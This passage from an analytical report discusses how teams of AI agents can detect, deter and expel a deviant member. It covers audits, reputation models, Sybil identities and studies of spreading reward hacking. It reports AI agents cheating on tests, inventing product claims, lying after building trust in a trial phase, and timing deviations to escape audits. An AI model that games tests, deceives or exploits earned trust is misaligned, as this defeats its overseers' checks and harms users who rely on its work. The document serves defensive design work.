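A group can also use the record to expel a member. Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator*, trained a fire detector across five simulated cameras, one of them malicious. They used SafeguardSGD, an earlier method that adds up each member's updates over 10 and 30 rounds and permanently removes a member whose total drifts too far from the others. In one attack, the malicious camera sent a weakened version of its true update. SafeguardSGD removed the camera after about 17 rounds on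 average when the update was at half strength, and after 28 rounds at 70% strength. It never removed the camera at 80% strength or more, but at those strengths the attack changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

Krum, which keeps no record, still chose the malicious camera's update in about 35% of rounds when that update was at roughly half strength, but its accuracy was 95.4%, compared with 96.1% without an attack. The sabotage was mild because a weakened update still points in the right direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a record can identify an agent that deviates steadily, but weak evidence that removing such an agent prevents much harm.

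The attacker also behaved the same way in every round. A strategic agent could alternate between good and bad conduct, which would make its record misleading. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) presents a method for this case that relies on much shorter stretches of history. Over T rounds, it works nearly as well as the best methods for unchanging faults if members switch between honest and faulty in no more than about √T rounds. In 10,000 rounds, that allows switches in around 100, ignoring constants. With more switching, performance gets steadily worse.

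A deviant could instead stay so close to the honest members that no record reveals it. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) acknowledges that no distance-based score can isolate such a member, and limits the member's influence instead. Limiting influence is reasonable when smaller deviations do less harm, as in an average. But a vote to approve a change cannot be slightly wrong, and one bad approval can expose every customer record.

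### Earning trust before abusing it

If a single decision can do great harm, D may do better to build up trust and use it only on that decision. A rule like DynaTrust's can let an agent with a long good record commit dozens of violations before excluding it. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage an agent can do with trust earned this way.

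They began with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists use to describe how people change their opinions in a discussion. In each round, agent i's opinion becomes

bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)].

Here bᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i gives to each possible answer in round t, and sᵢ is its opinion before the discussion. Its stubbornness γᵢ is its attachment to that first opinion, and αᵢ is its reluctance to move from its current opinion. The weight wᵢⱼ is agent i's trust in agent j, and agent i's weights add up to 1.

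If the sound agents have no stubbornness (γ = 0), a single agent that never changes its opinion will eventually bring all of them to that opinion, however little weight they give it. Some stubbornness limits its influence. Suppose sound reviewers A, B and C each give 20% weight to their first opinion and 80% to an equal average of all four current opinions, while D never changes its opinion. Half of each sound reviewer's final opinion then comes from D. If they cut D's weight in the average from 25% to 4% and divide the rest equally among themselves, D's share of their final opinions falls to about 14%. More stubbornness would also protect them, but it would make real agreement harder to reach.

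Abedini and colleagues found that the model explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the opinions language-model agents stated during discussions, depending on the language model and task. When they fitted it only to the early rounds, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10, although opinions had often settled by then, which makes them easier to predict.

In the attacks, one agent received a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and orders to defend it for ten rounds. The attack success rate is the share of sound agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, counting only questions that the sound agents all got right without an attacker. In groups of six, the rate averaged 0.65 when the attacker was at the centre of a star-shaped network and 0.24 when it was at the edge. When all the agents were connected to one another, the rate was 0.33.

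The defence gave each agent a trust weight based on how often it was right. To measure this, a system owner compared the answers each agent gave before any discussion with known correct answers. The owner then attached the weights to the agents' messages and told the agents to follow trusted peers instead of the majority. In one version, the owner set the weights in a trial phase of ten questions and never changed them. An agent's weight was the square of its accuracy, so an agent that was right 80% of the time got 0.64. Another version also updated the weights on a random 20% of the real questions.

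These are the attack success rates, averaged over the networks and two sets of questions:

| Model | No defence | Trial phase only | Trial phase only, attacker behaves well in it | Trial phase and random updates, attacker behaves well in trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
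| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The trial phase worked well against an attacker that lied throughout. When the attacker answered correctly during the trial and lied afterwards, every group did much worse than it would have with no defence. This is likely because the sound agents followed their instructions and deferred to the agent with the best record.

Random updates undid most of this damage, but only Qwen3-235B and Ministral-3-14B ended up better off than with no defence. Against this attacker, groups using the other three models would have been safer without trust weights.

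The updates also had two advantages that a real team may lack. First, the owner knew the correct answers, so every update moved trust in the right direction. To do the same, a code-review team would need a steady supply of test changes with known flaws. Second, the attacker lied on every question after the trial, so almost any check would catch it. If D lied on only one question in a hundred, there would be an 80% chance that nobody checked that question, and D's correct answers on the others would keep its weight high. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker interested only in particular decisions would be harder to find.

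With random updates and no trial phase, D would have no trial to exploit. Abedini and colleagues tested this version only against an attacker that lied from the start, so their experiments don't show how it would handle an attacker that behaved well for the first fifty questions.

### When deviation stops paying

Random checks can also deter an agent from deviating if it has something to lose. If D weighs costs and benefits, deviating does not pay when

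g < pL,

where g is the gain from deviating, p the probability of being caught and L the loss if caught. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 1,000, p must be above 0.1, so audits must catch more than one case in ten. If auditors notice only half of the bad approvals they examine, they must audit more than 20% of D's work.

The threshold is the same for an agent that plans to keep deviating until someone catches it. When p is 0.1, such an agent deviates ten times on average, counting the time it is caught, and gains 1,000 in total, which equals its loss.

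D can choose when to act, so it can behave well for years while it waits for a valuable opportunity. The condition must therefore hold for the most valuable opportunity D will ever see. If a bad approval is worth 5,000 to D and D can lose at most 1,000, even an audit of every change will not deter it. D has less to lose if its operator plans to retire it soon, or if it can return under a new identity.

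Auditing high-stakes changes more often therefore makes sense. Suppose that of 1,000 changes, a bad approval is worth 10 to D on 950 and 500 on the other 50, that D loses 1,000 if caught, and that auditors catch every bad approval they examine. Deterring D then requires auditing slightly more than 1% of the small changes and 50% of the large ones. That comes to about 35 audits, whereas a single rate for all changes would have to exceed 50%, or more than 500 audits. If D would gain more from a bad approval than it would lose by being caught, audits can't deter it, and the group has to use masking to stop the approval from taking effect.

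All of this assumes that D cannot predict the audits. If the auditor always checks one change a week, D is safe for the rest of the week once that check is over, so the auditor should decide separately whether to check each change. The auditor should also make that decision after D has committed to its verdict. In *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025), a design for training models across many devices, each device publishes a hash of its model before anyone draws the random number that determines how the others will check it, so it cannot adapt the model to the check. A review team could similarly record D's signed verdict before deciding whether to audit it.

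### Why good reputations fade

If D's main loss is its good reputation, the size of the loss depends on how strongly others react to a lapse. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies this in a game where one long-lived player deals with a series of short-lived ones. The short-lived players see only a public signal of the long-lived player's actions, and the signal is sometimes misleading. They also don't know whether the long-lived player is committed to good behaviour or behaves well only when it benefits from doing so.

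The paper proves that a player of the second kind cannot pretend forever if good behaviour is not already in its interest in a single round. Once its reputation is strong, one bad signal hardly affects what others believe, so it loses almost nothing from a small lapse. It therefore has a reason to lapse repeatedly, and the lapses eventually reveal what it is.

Suppose engineers later revert 2% of a careful reviewer's approvals and 8% of a careless reviewer's, and a group is 99.9% sure that D is careful rather than careless. One revert lowers the group's confidence only to 99.6%. If D is careless from now on, confidence typically takes about 130 approvals to fall from 99.9% to 50%. By then engineers will have reverted about ten of D's approvals, compared with two or three for a careful reviewer.

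The result is reassuring about agents that keep deviating, but it puts no limit on how long discovery may take. It is little help against an agent that needs to deviate only once.

A good reputation can last, however, if others can see every action, because a single lapse would expose the player and so gives it a reason to protect its reputation. Reputations can also last if others always have some reason for fresh doubt. Cripps and colleagues suggest models in which the player's type can change over time. This fits software agents well, since any model update could turn a careful reviewer into a careless one. A group that allows for this will never be so sure of D that a lapse makes no difference.

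Giving old results less weight, as the Beta rule can, has a similar effect, though economic theory offers limited guidance on how fast to reduce that weight. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) points out that most models of reputation with limited records assume that others observe the player's recent actions perfectly. But a code reviewer's recent work is usually harder to judge than their older work, because its flaws have had less time to appear.

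### Whether agents respond to penalties

Deterrence works only if an agent notices a penalty, connects it with its own conduct and cares about the result. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested this with language-model agents that sold products in a simulated marketplace. The agents wrote their own listings and could attract buyers by inventing features. Under competitive pressure, they did so in 63% to 80% of listings, even when instructed to be honest.

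The marketplace could not check the claims and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowered a seller's reputation by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, k − τ),

where r is the seller's current reputation, k is its complaint rate, and c sets the overall severity. The allowance τ is slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints, so honest sellers normally pay nothing. In simulations they kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a flat penalty.

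The λ term makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers because buyers examine their claims less closely, so a lie is less likely to produce a complaint. Under the condition g < pL, a lower chance of being caught requires a larger loss. Yang and colleagues set λ at about 3.6, which makes the penalty 4.6 times as heavy at the highest reputation as at the lowest. The figure depends on how quickly scrutiny falls as reputation rises, which they assumed rather than measured.

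The penalty alone barely changed the sellers' behaviour. It changed when they also received a short note after each drop in reputation. The note asked them to reconsider what might have lowered their reputation and sales, but did not mention honesty. When the sellers kept this lesson in memory, invented claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 for the other two. A general note to reflect, given at the same moments, had almost no effect. When the original instructions explained the penalty, the rate of invented claims stayed near 50%.

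These agents therefore responded to a penalty only when their prompt drew attention to it. An operator that wanted an honest agent could add such a note, but one that profited from its agent's lies would have no reason to. The penalty still protected buyers when sellers ignored it, because sellers with low reputations made fewer sales. Similarly, reducing the weight of D's vote limits the harm D can do, whether or not D cares about the reduction.

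A patient seller could also lie indefinitely without penalty by keeping its complaint rate at the threshold τ. Yang and colleagues calculate that such a seller would mislead about 2% of buyers under their usual assumptions, and about 9% if only 30% of misled buyers complained. When they told language models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B to try this, the models misjudged the threshold, invented 47% to 77% of their added claims and lost their reputations. Stronger models may judge the threshold better.

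If D has drifted, it may not detect that it is doing anything wrong. A penalty then gives it no clear reason to change, and it could change the wrong thing, for example by rejecting sound code more often. Random audits can still find the problem, but someone else has to correct or replace D.

The language model inside D may also have no stake in D's standing. A loss of standing then falls on D's operator, who may lose a contract or have to pay compensation. The threat of these losses can deter an operator from ordering bad approvals. If the model deviates against its operator's wishes, the threat can only encourage the operator to test and supervise it more carefully.

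### What patience gains against a quorum

A fixed quorum limits a lone deviant without any of these incentives. D always has one vote, so there is no equivalent of the trial phase that raised attack success to 0.95 for GPT-OSS-120B. D can still use the time to learn what the others overlook.

A group of deviants has more to gain by waiting, because masking by itself never removes anyone. Seven reviewers with a quorum of five can tolerate two deviants. As the team replaces members over the years, a patient attacker might gain control of new reviewers one at a time and have each of them review honestly. With three reviewers, the attacker can block every change, and with five it can merge anything. Until they act, detection doesn't help either, because there is no misconduct to find. Once they approve a bad change, auditors can examine it and expel them, whereas a group that relies only on masking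 would remain under the attacker's control.

When a team draws a few reviewers for each change from a larger pool, colluders have another reason to wait, since a later draw may give them a majority. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) describes the same problem in distributed training, where a server that samples some of the workers in each round will sometimes pick a faulty majority even when most workers are honest. The paper solves this by including information from earlier rounds, so that honest workers are always in the majority. This doesn't carry over to code review, because a reviewer's verdicts on earlier changes give no information about a new one.

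Suppose five of 20 reviewers are colluding, and the team draws four at random for each change, with a quorum of three. For about one change in 31, at least three of the four will be colluders. The colluders can review honestly the rest of the time and approve a flawed change only when they have enough votes to merge it alone. If the team drew ten reviewers with a quorum of seven, the five colluders could never merge a change without help, but each change would need two and a half times as many reviews.

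## Whether identities last

An attacker might need years to gain control of five reviewers out of seven, but can create the five in an afternoon if anyone can register a reviewer. Easy registration also makes detection less useful, because expelling D achieves little if its operator can enrol the same agent the next day as E, with no record.

### Votes that one party can multiply

Masking depends on an accurate count of the members. Suppose ten sound reviewers use a quorum of seven. An attacker who adds seven Sybil identities can merge anything. The group could raise its quorum as it grows, to keep the usual guarantee against faults in fewer than a third of its members. The attacker would then need 21 identities to merge a change alone, but only five to block every change.

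Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether members could prevent this without a trusted authority to vouch for each identity. They could require each identity to prove it has its own resources, for example by solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. A system that tolerates faults in one third of its identities then tolerates them in only one thirtieth of the real participants. The members must also test every identity at the same moment, or the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and pass as any number of members.

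Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If q members must vouch for each newcomer, q colluding members can admit as many fake identities as they like.

Douceur concluded that large systems need a central authority, explicit or implicit, to tell participants apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that researchers most often cite certification by such an authority as the remedy, and that the authority must somehow ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity.

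A proof of guilt remains valid however many identities an attacker has, but it identifies only a key, and the attacker can generate another with almost no effort.

### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

Whitewashing harms honest newcomers as well as the attacker's victims. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; journal version 2001) studies a community in which strangers meet in pairs. If both players cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see each pseudonym's history.

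If names are permanent, full cooperation is possible. The others punish a cheat for one round, during which it must cooperate while its partner cheats. The cheat therefore gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so cheating brings no net gain if players have at least an even chance of playing that round. If players can change names freely, the cheat takes a new one and the others treat it as a newcomer.

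The community can restore the punishment by treating every newcomer like a cheat. Newcomers must first cooperate with established players who cheat them. Whitewashers then gain nothing, but honest newcomers are cheated too, and each of these meetings produces a total payoff of 1 instead of 2.

A gentler rule would have everyone trust newcomers until somebody cheats, then stop cooperating. One malicious player or accidental keystroke would therefore end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that when such mistakes can happen, no stable arrangement in a large population achieves substantially more cooperation than making newcomers earn trust before others cooperate with them.

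A review team could impose dues by ignoring a new reviewer's first 100 votes. D would then lose its influence each time it returned, but the team would also pay for 100 uncounted reviews from every sound newcomer. Anthropic's reviews generally cost $15 to $25 each, so this would come to $1,500 to $2,500 per newcomer.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. An entry fee lets the group trust newcomers at once, but keeps out honest ones who expect to gain less than the fee. An authority could also issue each person a single pseudonym for each community, without revealing who the person is. This prevents whitewashing, but it needs the kind of authority that Douceur described.

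### Reputation as something to cash in

A good reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either earn fees honestly or take part of the money that customers entrust to it and start again under a new identity.

The model is easiest to follow when reputation changes very slowly. Let v be the value of the business that an agent handles in each period, φ the share it earns in fees, and θ the share it could steal. The agent values income in the next period at a fraction β of the same income now. Honest work is then worth

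φv / (1 − β),

and cheating is worth

θv − K + R,

where K is the direct cost of starting again and R is the value of future business under the new identity.

Suppose v is 100, φ is 0.06, θ is 0.7 and β is 0.9. Honest work is worth 60. If a new identity costs 5 and attracts only 1% as much business, cheating is worth about 65.5, so the agent cheats. If the new identity costs 15 instead, cheating is worth about 55.5, so the agent stays honest. The agent is better off honest when a new identity costs more than about 10.5. This threshold would be higher if a new identity could rebuild its record quickly, because R would be larger.

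A better reputation can make cheating more or less tempting, depending on the other numbers. In this example, each extra unit of business adds 0.7 to the value of cheating and 0.6 to the value of honest work, so temptation grows with reputation. If β is 0.95, the agent cares more about the future and each unit adds 1.2 to the value of honest work, so a better reputation makes the agent more reliable. A group that gives its most trusted members the most valuable work therefore needs to know which case it is in.

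Gatta and colleagues also compare two consequences of cheating. The agent either keeps its identity and receives a bad rating, or has to start again with almost no record. Starting again generally deterred more cheating in their calculations, because a single bad rating leaves much of a long record intact. But this holds only if a new identity begins with little trust.

### Why more audits cannot make up for a cheap restart

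In the model, an agent that cheats always loses its reputation, but real auditors miss some cases. Deterrence therefore depends on the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss. If D can start again, its loss can't exceed what it must spend to do so, including the time needed to regain a full vote.

Suppose a bad approval is worth 100 to D.

| Cost of starting again | Share of bad approvals that auditors must catch |
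|---|---|
| 1,000 | More than 10% |
| 200 | More than 50% |
| 125 | More than 80% |
| 50 | No share is enough |

In the last row, D gains 50 before each expulsion, even if auditors catch every bad approval. After 20 expulsions, D is 1,000 ahead. Better auditors would shorten each of D's stays, but the attack would stay profitable unless the group raised the cost of entry or checked approvals before they took effect.

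### Deposits and what they cost honest agents

A deposit that an agent forfeits for misconduct can deter the agent even if its name is worthless, because the group already holds the money. In the example where a new identity costs 5, a deposit of 20 reduces the value of cheating from about 65.5 to 45.5. If tying up the money costs the agent 3% of the deposit per period, the value of honest work falls from 60 to 54. That is still more than cheating is worth, so the agent stays honest, but every honest agent loses a tenth of its income.

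Larger deposits have other drawbacks. Gatta and colleagues show that an honest agent puts less effort into quality as its deposit rises, because extra business earns it less. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can increase the temptation to cheat for agents that handle a lot of business, although in the slow-changing case it never makes an honest agent start cheating. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents misconduct, in a form that costs the agent little to tie up.

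Deposits work better for payments than for code review. An agent that takes a customer's money has stolen a known amount, but approving code that lacks a permission check could expose records worth far more than any reviewer could deposit. The group also needs a way to decide when a reviewer forfeits its deposit. Two contradictory signed votes would be sufficient evidence, but a bad approval usually would not be.

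### What happened in open agent markets

Identities cost almost nothing under ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains. Agents from different organisations can use it to find one another and read public ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 173,473 registrations on three blockchains, from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. With identities this cheap, only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

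Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate the agent, without a deposit or proof of a transaction. An owner can get around this restriction by opening another account. The researchers looked for this by tracing the first funds in each reviewer's account, and flagged reviewers whose funds led back to a common source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers | Flagged as Sybils | Rated agents with no other ratings | Median cost of moving a score past 90 |
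|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BSC | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

The flagged shares should probably be read as suspected Sybils, not proven ones, because a platform might fund accounts for many independent users. Some platforms already register agents in bulk for other people. One account on Base received 6,975 agent identities and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. But the largest groups of flagged reviewers reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks automated.

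The motive is also unclear, because among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BSC. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether any of this caused financial losses.

The weakness of the ratings is much clearer. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of them came with no proof of payment or link to a task. A single rating could move the median agent's average past 90. Replacing the average with a median would reduce the influence of one extreme rating, but an attacker could still outvote four honest ratings with five fake ones, for about 1.4 cents on Base. The researchers therefore recommend using a median or trimmed mean and limiting the influence of each person or organisation, rather than each account.

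### Making fake identities useless

Two recent designs let attackers create as many identities as they like, but try to ensure the extra ones give them no advantage. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds ratings from payments that agents have already made. Its data cover 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, made through x402, a system for automated online payments.

Anduin rates new providers for a buyer by finding other customers of the providers the buyer already uses and checking which new providers those customers pay. Suppose a buyer has paid a known provider $4, and another customer has paid that provider $8 and a new provider $8. In the basic version, this path adds at most $4 to the new provider's rating, because a path can add no more than its smallest payment. A refined version relaxes the limit set by the buyer's own payment when several customers have paid both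 providers.

An attacker can create a thousand customers that pay its own provider and still keep the money. But those customers count toward its rating only if they also pay providers that the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's rating cannot exceed the amount it has paid to outside providers, however many identities it creates.

In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, an attacker had to spend $8,259, or 20% of the buyers' total spending, to rank first for all of them under the refined version. A place in the top 25 cost only $554, or 1.3% of spending. Under an ordinary recommendation method that counts shared customers, ranking first cost $358. The two methods predicted about equally well which new provider a buyer would choose, ranking the right one first for about 23% of buyers.

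The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't control any provider the buyer already uses. A patient attacker could break this assumption by doing honest work first, then promote its other providers for little more than transaction fees. Anduin also can't rate a new provider until somebody connected to the buyer has paid it, so honest newcomers again have to wait. Payments show only that customers bought something, which is weak evidence of quality when flaws take months to appear.

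*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money buyers can lose. Each link between two agents has a capacity, the amount that one trusts the other to handle. A payment goes through only if paths of links from the buyer to the provider have enough unused capacity, which the system then reserves. A good report from the buyer frees the reserved capacity and adds a direct link to the provider. A bad report permanently removes the reserved capacity.

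If the links from honest agents to an attacker's agents have a total capacity of 20, honest agents can have at most 20 at risk at any time, no matter how many identities are added on the attacker's side. This limit held in tests with 10,000 Sybil identities, while the amount at risk under two simple rules based on total ratings grew 10,000-fold.

New providers can buy their first capacity with a non-refundable fee of the same amount. A provider that pays 10 to enter can initially put only 10 at risk, so it gains nothing by cheating once and returning under a new name. This is a good answer to whitewashing because the entry fee rises with the damage a newcomer could do.

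However, the limit applies only at a given moment. Honest work earns a provider more capacity, which it could later abuse. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline for reports, as would often happen with code review, the system frees the capacity and the provider can cheat again.

AgentValve can also be expensive and restrictive. Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, while the median payment in Anduin's data was $0.01. On a network of 1,055 accounts built from Ethereum transactions, 44% of sampled payments failed because the links had too little capacity. Larger simulated networks had far fewer failures, but real markets may not develop such dense links.

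AgentValve is closer to masking than to detection, since it limits losses without having to identify Sybils. But it replaces the count of members with a measure of trust, which starts with a set of accounts that the designers assume to be honest. Anduin starts with the buyer's existing providers. Both systems resist Sybils because fake accounts alone cannot create trust, but both need a trustworthy starting point.

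### Copy, model or operator

All these methods assume that a group knows what an identity refers to. For an AI agent, an identity could refer to the running copy, the model or the operator. Gatta and colleagues distinguish an identity in a protocol from the economic actor behind it, and point out that ERC-8004 records only the protocol identity.

Keeping a separate record for each running copy can reveal that a copy's memory is corrupted, and replacing that copy, as DynaTrust does, would fix the problem. If the fault is in the model, the new copy has it too, so replacing D amounts to whitewashing, even if nobody intended it.

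Short-lived copies make this worse. If a team starts a new copy for each change, no copy has a record of more than one review. A hundred copies might approve eight bad changes between them without any one copy looking suspicious. Pooling their results would show that the model's error rate is much higher than the 2% the team expects from a sound reviewer.

A model's record should be specific to its version, instructions and tools, since any of these can change its behaviour. Otherwise one operator's bad instructions would damage the reputation of everyone who uses the same model. The group also needs to know when the supplier changes the model. If A, B and C run on the same version as D, expelling that version would leave no reviewers.

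Penalties make the most sense for the operator, which can pay a deposit, lose a contract and profit from a bad approval. An operator also usually outlasts its agents. But it can set up new companies, and a penalty doesn't give it a way to fix a model that deviates against its wishes.

A group has good reason to record each agent's operator, model version and individual copy. It can limit votes per operator to stop Sybils, pool error rates by model version to find shared faults, and keep each copy's history to find corrupted memory. Limiting votes per operator won't prevent correlated errors if several operators use the same model, so the group may also need to limit votes per model.

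### Who controls the membership list

A company that runs all its own reviewers can act as the authority that Douceur described. It decides which agents join, knows which model each one uses, and can keep D's record when it restarts D under another name. It has little need for entry fees, and deposits would be pointless because it would be paying itself. A fixed quorum and lasting records are much more practical for such a team than for an open market.

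The company still has to keep control of the list. If a reviewer can create accounts, start other reviewers or, as at Bashi AI, use someone else's credentials, it may be able to add votes from inside the company. Only a person or system that the reviewers cannot control should be able to add reviewers and issue their keys.

Several companies that share a review system could each vouch for their own agents. If each company had one vote, however many agents it ran, it would gain nothing by creating more. With four companies and a quorum of three, the group could tolerate one dishonest company, provided that the four were separate. The companies would need to check this only when they admitted a new partner, whereas an open market has to check whether each unknown agent is separate from the others.

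## The cost of keeping a deviant agent and of expelling a sound one

A company that controls its own membership list can remove D at any time, but it may be wrong about D. Masking lets the team put off that decision, though leaving D among the other reviewers in the meantime has drawbacks too.

### Masked faults that build up

As Haeberlen and colleagues warned, a quorum can hide deviants until there are too many for it to mask.

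Suppose each of seven reviewers has a 2% chance per month of becoming deviant, independently of the others, and stays deviant until someone replaces it. With a quorum of five, the group tolerates two deviants. If nobody looks for deviants, the chance that the group has three or more is about 18% after one year and 55% after two. If the team finds and replaces every deviant at the end of each month, the chance of having three or more at once during the first year is about 0.3%.

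The team can also prevent this build-up without being sure who is deviant. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) lists a recovery strategy as one of the three parts of an intrusion-tolerant system, along with a masking protocol and a rule for how many copies to run. A controller for each server estimates whether an attacker has compromised it and decides when to restore it. Restoring a sound server usually causes only a short interruption, so the controller can restore a server on evidence too weak to justify expelling it. Restarting a language-model reviewer also causes little disruption, but it repairs only the reviewer's memory, not its model.

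### What agents learn from a teammate's cheating

One deviant can push the group past its fault bound if other agents start to imitate it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and analysis before running them. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

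The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway. This is reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

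When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not. Of the agents who could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without it.

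A single accepted cheat had most of the effect:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The experiments on rejected cheats matter most for masking. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents also copied a cheat that had been "rejected" from the start. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat (34%) cheated too. That experiment had no comparison group of agents that saw no cheat. In Vaid's other experiments, between zero and 44% of such agents cheated, depending largely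 on the instructions, so the 34% may overstate the effect of the rejected cheat.

Vaid suggests that when a cheat is accepted, other agents learn that cheating is allowed and see a method that works. If the cheat is rejected, they no longer have permission, but they can still see the method.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

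Agents cheated after seeing honest teammates fail, as well as by imitation. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, whereas none did when the record was empty. The spread of cheating also depended on the task. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem Vaid gave the networks.

Warnings helped most before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the chat that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. In an experiment with one unlabelled cheat and 80 agents, 61 cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks, cheating after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

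These results are a serious concern for a group that filters its agents' outputs but leaves the agents in contact. A quorum can keep D's bad work out of the product while the other agents go on reading it. If two of them adopt D's methods, the group has three deviants, even though D never won a vote. Hiding rejected work from the other agents seems a sensible precaution, but Vaid left the question of whether it stops the spread to future research. None of the experiments removed the cheater, so they show that contact is dangerous but not that expulsion would end the danger. The agents tested also wrote code, and reviewers may not pick up lax standards from one another in the same way.

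### When the cheat outlasts the cheater

The closest evidence on expulsion comes from Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small models in a way that led them to cheat, for example by adding a configuration file that reports failing tests as passing. They then showed these models' code to untrained agents as examples, showed those agents' code to the next agents, and so on. Only the first agents in each chain had contact with the original cheater.

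On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally reduced the share of cheats along the chain. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had gone. One kind of cheat became more common in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that began with it, and the agents justified it more often and more persuasively in code comments.

Hu and colleagues explain the difference with a propagation factor,

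R = kθ₁ / u₀.

Here k is the number of example programs an agent sees, θ₁ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of those examples is a cheat, and u₀ is the chance that it produces a passing program when none of them is. Under their assumptions, a small share of cheats grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. With five examples and a θ₁ of 0.1, R is 0.625 for a task that agents solve 80% of the time, but 1.25 for one they solve 40% of the time. Cheats spread more easily on hard tasks because fewer honest programs pass and compete with them.

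Expelling D would therefore not be enough if its code stayed in the repository as an example. Agents that had read the code might also need a restart. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the increase disappeared.

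Keeping a cheater can also distort how a team assigns work. Hu and colleagues had coordinator agents choose among four coders based on their cost, past code and past test results. Several coordinators chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same model, because cheating had improved its test results. A reputation score based on those tests would also favor the cheater.

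Susceptibility varies widely between models and settings. Given five examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. But in Vaid's experiments, a Claude model resisted and OpenAI models gave in. A team can't assume that a model that resists one kind of cheat will resist another.

### Why most of the accused may be sound

These costs are a reason to remove deviants early, but the evidence is weaker then. When deviants are rare, most of the agents flagged by even a good detector are sound.

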